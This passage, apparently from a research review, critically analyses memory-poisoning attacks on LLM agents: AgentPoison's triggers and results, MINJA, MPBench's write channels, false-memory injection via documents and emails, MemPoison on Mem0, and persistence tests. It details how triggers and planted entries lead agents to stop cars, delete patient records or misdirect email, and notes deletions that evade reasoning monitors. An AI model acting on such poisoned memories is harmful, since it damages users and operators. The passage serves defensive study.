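The typing error hardly affects a human reader but raises the perplexity more than sevenfold, while reversing the meaning less than doubles it. *R&R* (2021), an attack on text classifiers, uses perplexity as a stand-in for fluency but likewise leaves the final judgment of fluency and meaning to human readers. Fluent text can also be false. In one experiment in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), poisoned financial texts had a lower average perplexity than genuine ones.

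A trigger's plausibility in context needs a separate test from its fluency. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on document retrieval, uses a language model to rate fluency regardless of content, and separately measures how well a sentence follows from its neighbours. A trigger can be fluent but out of place, such as a grammatical remark about gardening in a passenger's request for a lift to the airport.

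Context also affects whether an agent uses what it retrieves. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested false memories planted in AI assistants and found that they worked best when they resembled useful background to the task, such as a user's preference. In tests of agent actions on closely related tasks, models used a retrieved false memory 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In tests of assistant behaviour that also required the system to find the memory, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related tasks and in at most 1% of distant ones, partly because memories are harder to retrieve for distant tasks. AgentPoison's trigger is designed to overcome this retrieval problem, but it doesn't make an irrelevant example more useful to the agent.

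The coherence loss is computed on one query at a time and does not include the recorded action, so it does not measure whether an entry agrees with others in the store. An altered example can therefore have a fluent query but an action that contradicts every similar record in memory. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes poisoned experiences that copy the structure of genuine ones and concern the same kind of work, but contain unsafe reasoning that conflicts with them. A genuine example with only the trigger added agrees better with other entries, because its action is consistent with what the agent did in similar situations.

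An attack can fail even after the poisoned memory is retrieved if that memory conflicts with other evidence. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts a memory as used only if it changes the agent's behaviour, and notes that the agent may ignore it, reject it or give more weight to other evidence. AgentPoison's target loss accounts for such conflicts when the agent retrieves a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. When all the retrieved examples are poisoned, the agent sees no contradiction, even if many clean records elsewhere in memory support a different action.

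In MemPoison, the sentence linking the trigger to the harmful content serves another kind of coherence, within a single entry. Wang and colleagues point out that many memory systems summarise or paraphrase a conversation before saving it, and may reword the trigger or drop it as irrelevant, even if it reads well. When the trigger and the content depend on each other, a summary is less likely to keep one without the other. AgentPoison's attacker doesn't face this problem because they write to the memory directly.

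## What AgentPoison achieved on three agents

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent. Averaged over all tests, 81.2% of queries with the trigger retrieved only poisoned entries, and 62.6% ended in the effect the attacker wanted. The second figure is hard to interpret because it includes some mistakes the agents would have made without an attack.

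### The agents, their stores and the attacker's targets

Agent-Driver plans a car's path from a description of its surroundings. It retrieves several similar experiences from memory, and a language model picks the most relevant one. The question-answering agent uses the ReAct framework to answer questions from the StrategyQA dataset that require several steps of common-sense reasoning. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records.

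| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 23,000 experiences | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 700 experiences |
| Poisoned entries | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Poisoned entries relative to the store | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.29% |
| Tokens in the trigger | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Test queries | 250 | 229 | 100 |
| Target action (ASR-a) | A sudden stop | A reasoning step that mentions the trigger | A reasoning step that announces the deletion of a patient's data |
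| Final effect (ASR-t) | A planned path too far from the correct one | A wrong or unhelpful answer | A delete command in the agent's code |

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues claim a poison rate below 0.1% on each agent. This is true of the first two agents, but the third had two poisoned entries in a memory of 700, or 0.29%. Even one poisoned entry would exceed 0.1% of a memory that small.

EHRAgent, the health agent, normally starts with only four experiences in memory and adds more as it works. Nearly all the attacks in the study succeeded often on a memory that small, so Chen and colleagues added 700 experiences from successful runs to make the test harder. A newly installed EHRAgent would therefore be easier to attack than the one they tested.

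AgentPoison tested each agent with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and with two kinds of embedder, contrastive and end-to-end, for four combinations per agent. Developers train a contrastive embedder on its own to place matching texts closer together than unrelated ones, and an end-to-end embedder jointly with the language model that will use the retrieved text.

### High retrieval, fewer final effects

The next table shows each agent's published results, averaged over its four combinations. The last column compares each agent's clean accuracy under attack with its accuracy before the attack.

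| Agent | ASR-r | ASR-a | ASR-t | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% | −0.35 points |
| Question answering | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% | −1.75 points |
| Health records | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% | +2.00 points |

The best-known claim in AgentPoison's abstract is an average attack success rate of at least 80% on each agent. That figure matches the overall average for retrieval, but the claim is false for the question-answering agent, where retrieval success averaged only 63.8%. For the attack's final effect, the success rate was well below 80% on every agent.

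Chen and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.74 points, which matches their results only if every rise in accuracy counts as zero. If rises offset losses, the average loss is 0.03 points. The average is small either way, but the question-answering agent lost 4 points with Llama 3 and the end-to-end embedder, more than the 1% maximum stated in the abstract.

For comparison, they tested four other ways of choosing a trigger, with the same number of poisoned entries. GCG, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, looks for strings that make a model produce a chosen output. AutoDAN was designed to write fluent prompts that get round a model's safety training. CPA is the corpus poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues, and BadChain is a backdoor that works through examples of faulty reasoning. These are the averages over all 12 combinations of agent, model and embedder:

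| Attack | ASR-r | ASR-t | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 39% | −2.7 points |
| BadChain | 27% | 42% | −3.9 points |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 44% | −5.1 points |
| CPA | 58% | 49% | −6.0 points |
| AgentPoison | 81% | 63% | −0.03 points |

AgentPoison has the best average in every column. Its advantage is clearest on the two goals its losses directly optimize, which are retrieving poisoned entries for triggered queries and leaving other queries unaffected. CPA retrieves poisoned entries fairly well but harms ordinary queries the most, as expected, since it isn't designed to keep its entries from being retrieved for them.

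AgentPoison had a larger advantage in retrieval than in final effect, measured by ASR-t. It filled the retrieved set with poisoned entries four times as often as GCG, but its ASR-t was only about 1.6 times as high. On the health agent with Llama 3 and the contrastive embedder, AgentPoison retrieved only poisoned entries in every test and BadChain in 31.1%, yet both had an ASR-t of 65.6%, below CPA's 72.1%.

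### Mistakes that count as successes

ASR-t can exceed ASR-r partly because an agent sometimes produces the attacker's outcome on its own. This matters most for question answering, where any wrong or unhelpful answer counts as a successful attack.

| Question-answering agent | Not correct before the attack | ASR-t | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 33.3% | 58.6% | 25.3 points |
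| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 40.4% | 70.7% | 30.3 points |
| Llama 3, contrastive | 52.5% | 72.3% | 19.8 points |
| Llama 3, end-to-end | 49.0% | 72.5% | 23.5 points |

With Llama 3, the agent was right only about half the time without an attack. The attack raised the error rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, so most of the reported attack successes could be questions the agent would have got wrong anyway. If every question the agent originally got wrong stayed wrong, the attack still spoiled 38% to 51% of the answers that would have been right.

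In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, using Llama 3 and the end-to-end embedder, BadChain filled the retrieved set with poisoned entries in only 1.2% of tests, and the agent never produced the target reasoning step in those tests. BadChain's ASR-t was still 45.1%, slightly below the agent's ordinary error rate.

For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues give a collision as an example of a final effect, but they didn't measure collisions. They compared the planned path with the correct one over the next three seconds, and counted a success when the average squared distance between the two exceeded a threshold:

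(1/T) · ∫ ‖planned(s) − correct(s)‖² ds > τ

The paper gives no value for τ, so it is unclear how dangerous a path has to be to count. A car that stops on an empty road might stray far from the correct path without hitting anything. This may also explain some of GCG's apparent success. With Llama 3 and the contrastive embedder, GCG had an ASR-r of 12.5% and an ASR-t of 42.5% on the driving agent. AgentPoison's ASR-r was 78.0%, but its ASR-t was only 12 points higher than GCG's.

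A simple control, giving each agent the queries with the trigger but leaving its memory clean, would have separated the effect of the trigger from that of the poisoned entries. Odd words in a query may confuse an agent by themselves, and the published ASR-t figures include any such confusion. Without the control, the difference between AgentPoison and an unattacked agent is an upper estimate of what the poisoned entries contributed.

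The health agent has a stricter target, since a delete command is unlikely to appear by accident when a clinician asks a question. It is unclear how announcing a deletion relates to issuing the command. GPT-3.5 with the contrastive embedder announced a deletion in 97.9% of the tests with fully poisoned retrieval, but only 58.3% of all tests ended in the command. Llama 3 with the end-to-end embedder showed the reverse pattern, announcing a deletion in 7.7% of the tests with fully poisoned retrieval, while 68.9% of all tests ended in the command.

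The agent must have issued the delete command without announcing it in at least 58% of tests, even if every test without fully poisoned retrieval had ended in a deletion. Llama 3 may have copied the code from the poisoned examples and skipped the accompanying sentence. If so, ASR-a greatly understates the danger for this model, and a monitor that reads only the agent's stated reasoning would miss most of the deletions.

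### Removing one part of the attack at a time

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation with GPT-3.5 and the contrastive embedder. Each cell lists ASR-r, ASR-t and clean accuracy, in that order, as percentages.

| Version | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 80.0 / 56.8 / 91.1 | 65.5 / 58.6 / 65.7 | 98.9 / 58.3 / 72.9 |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4 / 51.0 / 87.8 | 25.5 / 42.0 / 57.1 | 65.6 / 37.7 / 65.6 |
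| Without compactness | 63.0 / 54.0 / 90.1 | 38.6 / 47.0 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 59.0 / 72.5 |
| Without the target constraint | 81.3 / 55.1 / 91.3 | 57.1 / 45.9 / 62.0 | 90.2 / 83.6 / 75.4 |
| Without coherence | 83.5 / 57.7 / 91.5 | 67.7 / 52.8 / 67.1 | 95.4 / 70.5 / 77.0 |

Both distance losses improve retrieval on all three agents, and uniqueness matters more. Removing uniqueness has the largest effect on the question-answering agent, where ASR-r falls by 40 points. The attack still has an ASR-t of 42.0%, but the agent's error rate on ordinary queries is 42.9%, so the trigger no longer makes any visible difference to the answers.

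In Chen and colleagues' results, removing the uniqueness loss lowers clean accuracy by 3.3, 8.6 and 7.3 points on the three agents, while removing the compactness loss lowers it by 1.0, 2.9 and 0.4. This contradicts their statement that clean accuracy depends more on compactness. The results make more sense than the statement, because the uniqueness loss keeps poisoned entries away from ordinary queries.

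As expected, the coherence constraint lowers the perplexity of triggered queries, but the size of the effect varies by agent. Without the constraint, perplexity rises from 14.8 to 36.6 on the driving agent and from 505 to 955 on the health agent. On the question-answering agent it rises only from 76.6 to 81.8, perhaps because the search already started from a phrase related to the task.

The target constraint is supposed to favour triggers that lead to the attacker's action. Dropping it lowers ASR-t on the question-answering agent by 13 points and hardly affects the driving agent. On the health agent, dropping it unexpectedly raises ASR-t from 58.3% to 83.6%, so the constraint appears to weaken the attack there.

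A difference in the tests may explain this. With 100 test queries, each rate should be a whole percentage unless it is averaged over repeated runs, but the published rates are not whole percentages. Ten of the twelve percentages for the reduced versions of the attack on the health agent are multiples of 1/61 (for example, 83.6% is 51 out of 61), which suggests a test set of 61 queries. None of the three percentages for the full attack is a multiple of 1/61. If the full attack ran on different queries, the comparison is unreliable. Even if all versions ran on the same 61 queries, chance could move a rate near 60% by about 12 points in either direction, so the smaller differences on this agent mean little.

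### How many entries the attack needs

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned entries and the length of the trigger. ASR-r averaged 62.0% with a single poisoned entry and was 79.0% with a single-token trigger. They don't name the agent used in these tests, but clean accuracy stayed at 90% or more, which only the driving agent reached in the main tests.

The one-entry and one-token tests were separate experiments. The one-entry test used a four-token trigger, and the one-token test used 32 poisoned entries. On their project page, Chen and colleagues claim a success rate of at least 60% for a single entry and a single-token trigger together, but the published experiments do not test that combination. It would probably do worse than either condition alone.

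The one-entry result is also hard to interpret. ASR-r requires every retrieved entry to be poisoned, which a single poisoned entry can satisfy only when k = 1. The paper never gives k, but it describes the driving agent as retrieving several experiences and then choosing one. Either the one-entry test used k = 1, or the 62.0% was measured by a looser criterion than ASR-r.

The same reasoning limits k in the main experiments. The health agent had two poisoned entries and an ASR-r close to 100%, so it must have retrieved no more than two examples, and the question-answering agent no more than four. If an operator set k higher, an attacker with so few entries could not fully succeed, though a mixture of poisoned and clean examples might still cause harm.

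Chen and colleagues give two practical reasons for the strict definition. If a model reviews the retrieved experiences and picks the best, as in Agent-Driver, the attacker can be certain of success only when every candidate is poisoned. Poisoning every candidate would also let the attack get past defences that process each retrieved text separately and then combine the results.

### Other embedders and altered triggers

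An attacker who doesn't know which embedder the target uses can optimise a trigger on a public one and hope it transfers. Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on five embedders (DPR, ANCE, BGE, REALM and ORQA) and tested each trigger on the other four and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, whose internals they could not inspect. They report that the triggers generally transferred well on all three agents, and best between embedders with the same kind of training.

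Chen and colleagues explain the transfer by suggesting that embedders trained on similar data have similar empty regions, so a trigger whose meaning is unusual for the agent's task should be far from ordinary queries in each of them. This is plausible, but it depends on the training data being similar. For the driving agent, they trained both embedders in the main experiment on the same published driving data, which should make transfer easier. Transfer to OpenAI's model is better evidence that the attack could work on a commercial system.

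AgentPoison then tested altered triggers, using GPT-3.5 to change the trigger in the query and leaving the poisoned entries as they were. This imitates a user who mistypes or misremembers the phrase. Each cell gives ASR-r, then ASR-t, in per cent.

| Change to the trigger | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 / 56.8 | 65.5 / 58.6 | 98.9 / 58.3 |
| Three random letters added | 46.9 / 45.0 | 84.9 / 57.0 | 90.3 / 53.8 |
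| One word added | 78.4 / 52.5 | 92.9 / 62.4 | 93.0 / 57.2 |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 66.0 / 49.7 | 88.0 / 58.1 | 85.1 / 50.0 |

On the driving agent, adding random letters to the trigger weakens the attack more than rewording it does. Chen and colleagues explain that a few letters can change more than three tokens and so alter the meaning of the whole phrase. Reworded triggers still work, so a defender who blocks one exact phrase will not stop the attack.

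The question-answering results for altered triggers probably come from a different configuration than the main experiment, so comparing the two cannot reliably show how altering a trigger affects this agent. Retrieval was 19 to 27 points higher with damaged triggers, but damaging a trigger should not raise retrieval. Clean accuracy also differed, at 50% to 52% in these tests and 65.7% in the main experiment. The altered triggers could not have caused that difference, because clean accuracy is measured on queries without a trigger and the poisoned entries did not change.

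### Perplexity filtering and rephrasing

Chen and colleagues also tried two defenses, filtering incoming queries by perplexity and rewording the whole query before retrieval. In the table, the results for the undefended agents are again from GPT-3.5 with the contrastive embedder. Each entry gives ASR-t, then clean accuracy.

| Defence | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
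| None | 56.8 / 91.1 | 58.6 / 65.7 | 58.3 / 72.9 |
| Perplexity filter | 47.2 / 74.0 | 61.2 / 54.1 | 59.6 / 70.2 |
| Rephrasing | 50.0 / 92.0 | 62.0 / 60.1 | 17.0 / 75.1 |

The perplexity filter is a poor defense against AgentPoison. On the driving agent it lowers ASR-t by 10 points but also lowers clean accuracy by 17, and on the other two agents it doesn't lower ASR-t at all. The filter works much better against GCG's garbled strings, with an ASR-t of 4.6% on the driving agent. This supports the claim that the coherence constraint helps AgentPoison's triggers pass as ordinary text, at least to GPT-2.

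The rephrasing defence fails on two agents but works well on the health agent, where it cuts ASR-t from 58.3% to 17.0% without lowering clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues report this result only in an appendix. Their main table of defences omits the health agent, and in the text beside it they describe the trigger as resilient to both defences.

Most of the improvement comes from retrieval, where ASR-r drops from 98.9% to 34.0%. ASR-r was still 85.1% in the earlier test, which reworded only the trigger and kept its meaning. When a model rewords the entire query, it can leave out anything that seems irrelevant to the question, and the health agent's two-token trigger is unrelated to a question about patients. A longer trigger that reads like an instruction or a remark is more likely to remain in some form. However, trigger length is only one difference between the agents, and nobody tested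 a longer trigger on the health agent under rephrasing.

The appendix result is the most useful one for an operator, because rephrasing requires one extra model call and protected the agent with the most destructive target action. The results on the other two agents show that an operator can't rely on rephrasing without testing it.

### Who puts the trigger in the query

The experiments insert the trigger into every attacked query automatically, but Chen and colleagues do not explain who would insert it in practice. Their illustration shows a passenger asking for a ride to the airport, with the trigger appended to the request. A passenger has no reason to add those words, and the optimised triggers for the other two agents are strings of names and places that no user would type by chance.

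Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, lists access to the channel that carries queries as an extra requirement of the attack, besides write access to the memory. The attacker could get this access through control of the user interface or through prompt injection, for example. Altering a form, a browser extension or a template that adds text to every request may also provide it. Each of these is a second compromise, separate from the poisoned memory.

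An attacker who can add text to the query might not need to poison the memory. AutoDAN's trigger for the driving agent was a fluent order to stop, and with GPT-3.5 and the contrastive embedder it reached an ASR-t of 53.6%, compared with 56.8% for AgentPoison. The memory still held poisoned entries in that test, so the order's effect by itself is unknown, but a direct command with a clean memory, which was not tested, could have achieved a similar rate.

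AgentPoison still has an advantage over a direct command when the command would attract attention. An odd pair of names is harder to spot in a log than an order to delete records. The attacker can also insert the same harmless-looking phrase in many places and decide later which queries should contain it. This makes the attack most plausible for an insider or someone who controls part of the software, and least plausible for an outsider who can only edit a public document.

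### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are old models, and later work has repeated only parts of the experiment. Gowda re-ran the retrieval stage while developing a detector for poisoned memories. Previous reproductions had mistakenly left the trigger out of the queries, which gave a success rate of 25%. With the trigger included, as the attack specifies, the rate was 100%.

This confirms that the trigger controls retrieval, but by a looser standard. Gowda counts a success if at least one of the k retrieved entries is poisoned, so the 100% is not comparable with the original 81.2%. The 25% means that a quarter of the queries without a trigger also brought a poisoned entry into the prompt, which the uniqueness loss should prevent. For the next stage, the agent's action, the comparison of attacks uses a modelled rate of 68% for AgentPoison.

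The 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks did measure behaviour, and its results varied widely between models. But its adapted version of AgentPoison was designed only to produce "I don't know" replies. Neither study tests whether a current model would copy a dangerous stop or a deletion from a retrieved example.

Research on other memory attacks suggests that whether retrieved poison changes an agent's behaviour depends on the model and on how the agent uses its memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) planted the same poisoned texts in agents built on four recent models. With GLM-5.3-Flash and a memory system called Letta, every retrieval the benchmark checked contained the poison, but later behaviour met the attacker's goal in only 15% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna with the same memory system retrieved the poison less often (72%) but met the goal more often (46%). GPT-5.4-mini with a system called Graphiti retrieved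 the poison 38% of the time and met the goal in 0.3% of cases. The study changed the agent's model and the model that manages its memory together, so either could explain the differences.

Newer models can still act on a false memory once it reaches them. In *Hidden in Memory*, even the most resistant model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used a retrieved false memory in most agent tests on closely related tasks. The full attack's success rate varied much more, from 3% to 66% for agent actions, because the attack also had to get the memory saved and retrieved. AgentPoison's experiments skip the saving stage because the attacker writes entries directly into the store.

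## How poisoned entries get into an agent's memory

AgentPoison's attacker writes entries directly into the store. With most agents, only the agent itself can write to its memory, so later researchers looked for ways to make it save the poisoned entry on its own. Such an attack has to succeed at three stages. The agent must save the entry, retrieve it in a later session (a new conversation or task that starts without the earlier text), and then act on it. The overall success rate is a product:

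P(success) = P(written) · P(retrieved, given written) · P(acted on, given retrieved)

If each of the three stages succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 73% of the time. If the rates are 99%, 90% and 10%, it succeeds only 9% of the time, although someone who saw only the first rate would think the attack almost certain to work.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents save text, based on what starts the write and what determines its content.

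| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to save something | The request itself |
| Standing policy | Incoming text that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) | The model's judgment |
| Compaction | A session that ends or grows too long | The model's summary of the session |
| Experience to procedure | A new kind of task, or recovery from an error | The model's judgment of which steps to reuse |

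The first channel is meant to let users ask an agent to remember something. But a language model receives the user's message, web pages and tool results as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably identify the source of each part, so a request on a web page can have the same effect. The standing-policy channel doesn't require a request. If the system prompt includes an instruction to save relevant information, the attacker only has to write something that looks relevant.

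During compaction, the model summarizes the whole session, with trusted and untrusted text mixed together. An attacker can trigger compaction by supplying enough text to reach the length limit. A poisoned procedure may become more entrenched with use, because an agent that refines its own procedures treats every step that ran without an error as sound.

### Six attack classes in MPBench

Dash and colleagues also built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. In each case, the agent performs a task that involves a poisoned document, email or other outside text. A language model then checks whether the attacker's instruction is in memory. If it is, the agent gets a related query in a new session, and the model checks whether the instruction affects the response. The table gives the write rate, followed by the rate of later effect, which covers both retrieving the instruction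 and acting on it.

| Attack class | What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Asks the agent to save something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Conditional command | Asks the agent to save something once the user gives an ordinary sign of agreement | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | Repeats a claim so that it seems important enough for the summary | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
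| Plausible fact | Presents false information that fits the saving policy | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| False precedent | Describes an invented past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Procedure insertion | Adds a harmful step to a task that the agent turns into a procedure | Not applicable | 58% / 62% |
| Average | | 34% / 17% | 67% / 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. This gap is much larger than the gap in write rates. HERMES saves entries more readily, and it puts them in the prompt without a search. On OpenClaw, the agent saved the conditional command almost four times as often as the explicit one, but the two attacks had about the same overall success rate (9% and 8%).

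All these results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the poisoned text also arrived in a block labelled untrusted, which may have made the agents more cautious than they would be in normal use.

### Ordinary queries to a shared memory

An attacker may also be a legitimate user of the agent. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and aims to make the agent answer about the wrong item when another user asks about a particular one. In a hospital, a doctor might ask for one patient's prescriptions and receive another's.

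The attacker needs a record that pairs a normal question about the first patient with reasoning that leads to the second. The agent would not produce that reasoning unprompted, so the attacker adds a false explanation of why the two patients are connected. The agent repeats the explanation in its own reasoning and saves the result. The attacker then asks again with shorter and shorter explanations. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and continues the pattern, until the explanation is no longer necessary. The last records contain ordinary questions, so they lie close to the questions other users will ask. MINJA needs no trigger, because the patient's ID is already in those questions.

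| Agent and data | Written | Later success |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, eICU | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The average success rates are 98.2% for writing the entries and 76.8% for the later attack. The attack rate covers all test queries, whether or not every write worked, so unlike MPBench's second rate, it doesn't need to be multiplied by the write rate.

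MINJA assumes that users share a memory, which limits the attack. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack a user's account if each user has a separate memory, but this requires a break-in, which MINJA otherwise avoids.

Harmless records can also crowd out the poisoned ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On eICU it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping agent it hardly changed. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from patient to patient, so harmless records more easily outrank the poisoned ones.

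### Earlier records about the same patient

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that MINJA's test conditions were idealised, because an agent in regular use would already have many legitimate memories. They attacked a health-record agent first when its memory was empty, then when it held six correct records, four of them general and two about the patient under attack.

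| Model | Memory at the start | Written | Later success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six correct records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Six correct records | 99.95% | 0% |

The Llama agent still accepted the poisoned entries almost every time but never acted on them. Sunil and colleagues think it followed the correct examples instead.

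MINJA's original tests included ordinary records, but the queries that Dong and colleagues added for other users were unrelated to the item under attack. Correct records about the same patient compete more strongly with poisoned ones because they closely match a new question about that patient and show the agent how to answer it. A hospital's agent would probably have such records for patients who had been there for some time, but not for a new arrival.

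The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment used one pair of patients, one test question and two attack queries, while Dong and colleagues used nine pairs per dataset and usually 15 attack queries per pair. It also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, whereas the original tests used embedders. The paper describes 50 versions of the attack, but the reported success rates of 6.67% and 26.67% are impossible with 50 runs and match 1 and 4 successes out of 15. A fall from 62% to 1 in 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true rate could be as high as 30%.

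### False memories from documents and emails

In *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker has no access to the agent and controls only a document that the user asks the agent to read. The document makes the agent save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. A language model developed the attack's template by trial and error, and the same template is used for all documents and false memories.

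In the best-known result, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of cases when it managed its own memory and the false memory was meant to change how it conversed. The table shows the later stages for the same kind of memory in closely related conversations.

| Model | Written by the model itself | Written by a separate memory manager | Retrieved, given written | Used, given retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
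| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 95% | 85% |

Multiplying the first, third and fourth columns gives about 50% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though GPT-5.5 had the higher write rate. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the write rate was 91.5% on GPT-5.5 but 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

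Write rates also depend heavily on the attacker's text. An older method, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time. The researchers repeated by hand some attacks that had already succeeded, this time on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the attack works on real products but does not measure how often, because only successful attacks were repeated.

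Some agents read incoming email without being asked. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that exploits this. In the paper's example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, the agent saves it, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Across five agents and four language models, about 98% of attempts got the poison into memory. The activation rate, which measures how often the poison was retrieved and changed the agent's behaviour, was about 60%.

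### Memory systems that extract, merge and deduplicate

Many agents process text before saving it. A memory system may extract the important facts, split them into separate entries, reword them, and merge or delete entries that overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that such a system may drop a trigger, reword it, or save it separately from the harmful content. If the two are separated, a query with the trigger may retrieve only a harmless entry.

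They compared several attacks on Mem0, a widely used memory system of this kind. Each cell gives the share of attempts written to memory, the share of triggered queries for which the poisoned entry ranked first, and the share that led to the attacker's answer.

| Attack | Personal assistant | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content without a trigger | 97 / 0 / 0% | 99 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
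| AgentPoison | 57 / 3 / 2% | 7 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 0% |
| MINJA | 17 / 14 / 3% | 17 / 6 / 3% | 53 / 17 / 14% |
| MemPoison | 98 / 98 / 95% | 94 / 94 / 94% | 97 / 95 / 91% |

Mem0 saved the harmful content in the first row almost every time, but the test queries never retrieved it as the top result. AgentPoison was not designed to pass through a system like Mem0.

MemPoison relies partly on the sentence that links the trigger to the harmful content. Its trigger also resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually keep names unchanged when they reword text. When the trigger didn't resemble a name, the poisoned entry ranked first for only 40% to 72% of triggered queries. Triggers of four or five tokens did worse than those of three because Mem0 was more likely to paraphrase or shorten them.

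Once saved, the triggered entries form the same kind of compact, separate cluster that AgentPoison's losses are designed to produce. This separation may also protect them from later maintenance, because a memory system usually updates an entry when a similar one arrives, and few ordinary entries are similar to these. After 40 further rounds of harmless dialogue, MemPoison still succeeded in at least 90% of tests, whether the system merged, updated or deleted old entries. Removing duplicates is more useful against attacks that depend on repetition. Torres and colleagues point out that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times.

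The model that decides what to save can make a large difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered queries from a memory that another system had written, MemPoison succeeded in 88% of tests. In HERMES, where Claude also decided what to save, the write rate was 20% and the attack succeeded in 12% of tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which seems to make the model more careful about saving a harmful claim than about using one it finds in memory. Most other models gave little protection in either role. With GPT-5.4, for example, the attack succeeded in 85% of tests when the model only answered queries and 71% when it also decided what to save. The HERMES attacker posed as the user in the chat, so the HERMES results do not show how well an outsider would do.

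### One poisoned message over many sessions

To test how long poison lasts, which a single follow-up query cannot show, *MemoryDojo* gives an agent a series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, each in a new session. The attacker adds one poisoned text to the result of a tool call, usually in the first session, and has no further contact with the agent. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, using poisoned texts that a language model had adapted to each memory system.

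| Memory system | Runs in which the poison was written | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% |

Graphiti stored the poison every time, but the poison went on to take effect less often than in any other system tested. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns only facts extracted from that record, and those facts can leave the poison out.

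The benchmark also separates the original entry from copies that the agent writes later. An agent that acts on the poison may save a record of its actions that also contains the attacker's instruction. With A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave poison in memory, as the findings of Xiong and colleagues had suggested.

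A long history of harmless use weakens the attack. In another set of runs, the agents first went through about 50 earlier conversations, then worked on tasks from all four domains. The poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Part of this drop comes from mixing the domains, so a fairer comparison is between Letta's mixed runs with and without the earlier conversations. Without them, Letta retrieved the poison in 56% of later sessions, and the poison affected about 15% of tasks. With them, it retrieved the poison in 8% of sessions, and no task was affected.

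An attack that affects few tasks can still pose a high risk over time. With Memora, 5.3% of tasks were affected, but these were spread over 45% of the runs, so nearly half the attackers would have achieved their goal at least once.

### Companies that promote themselves through memory

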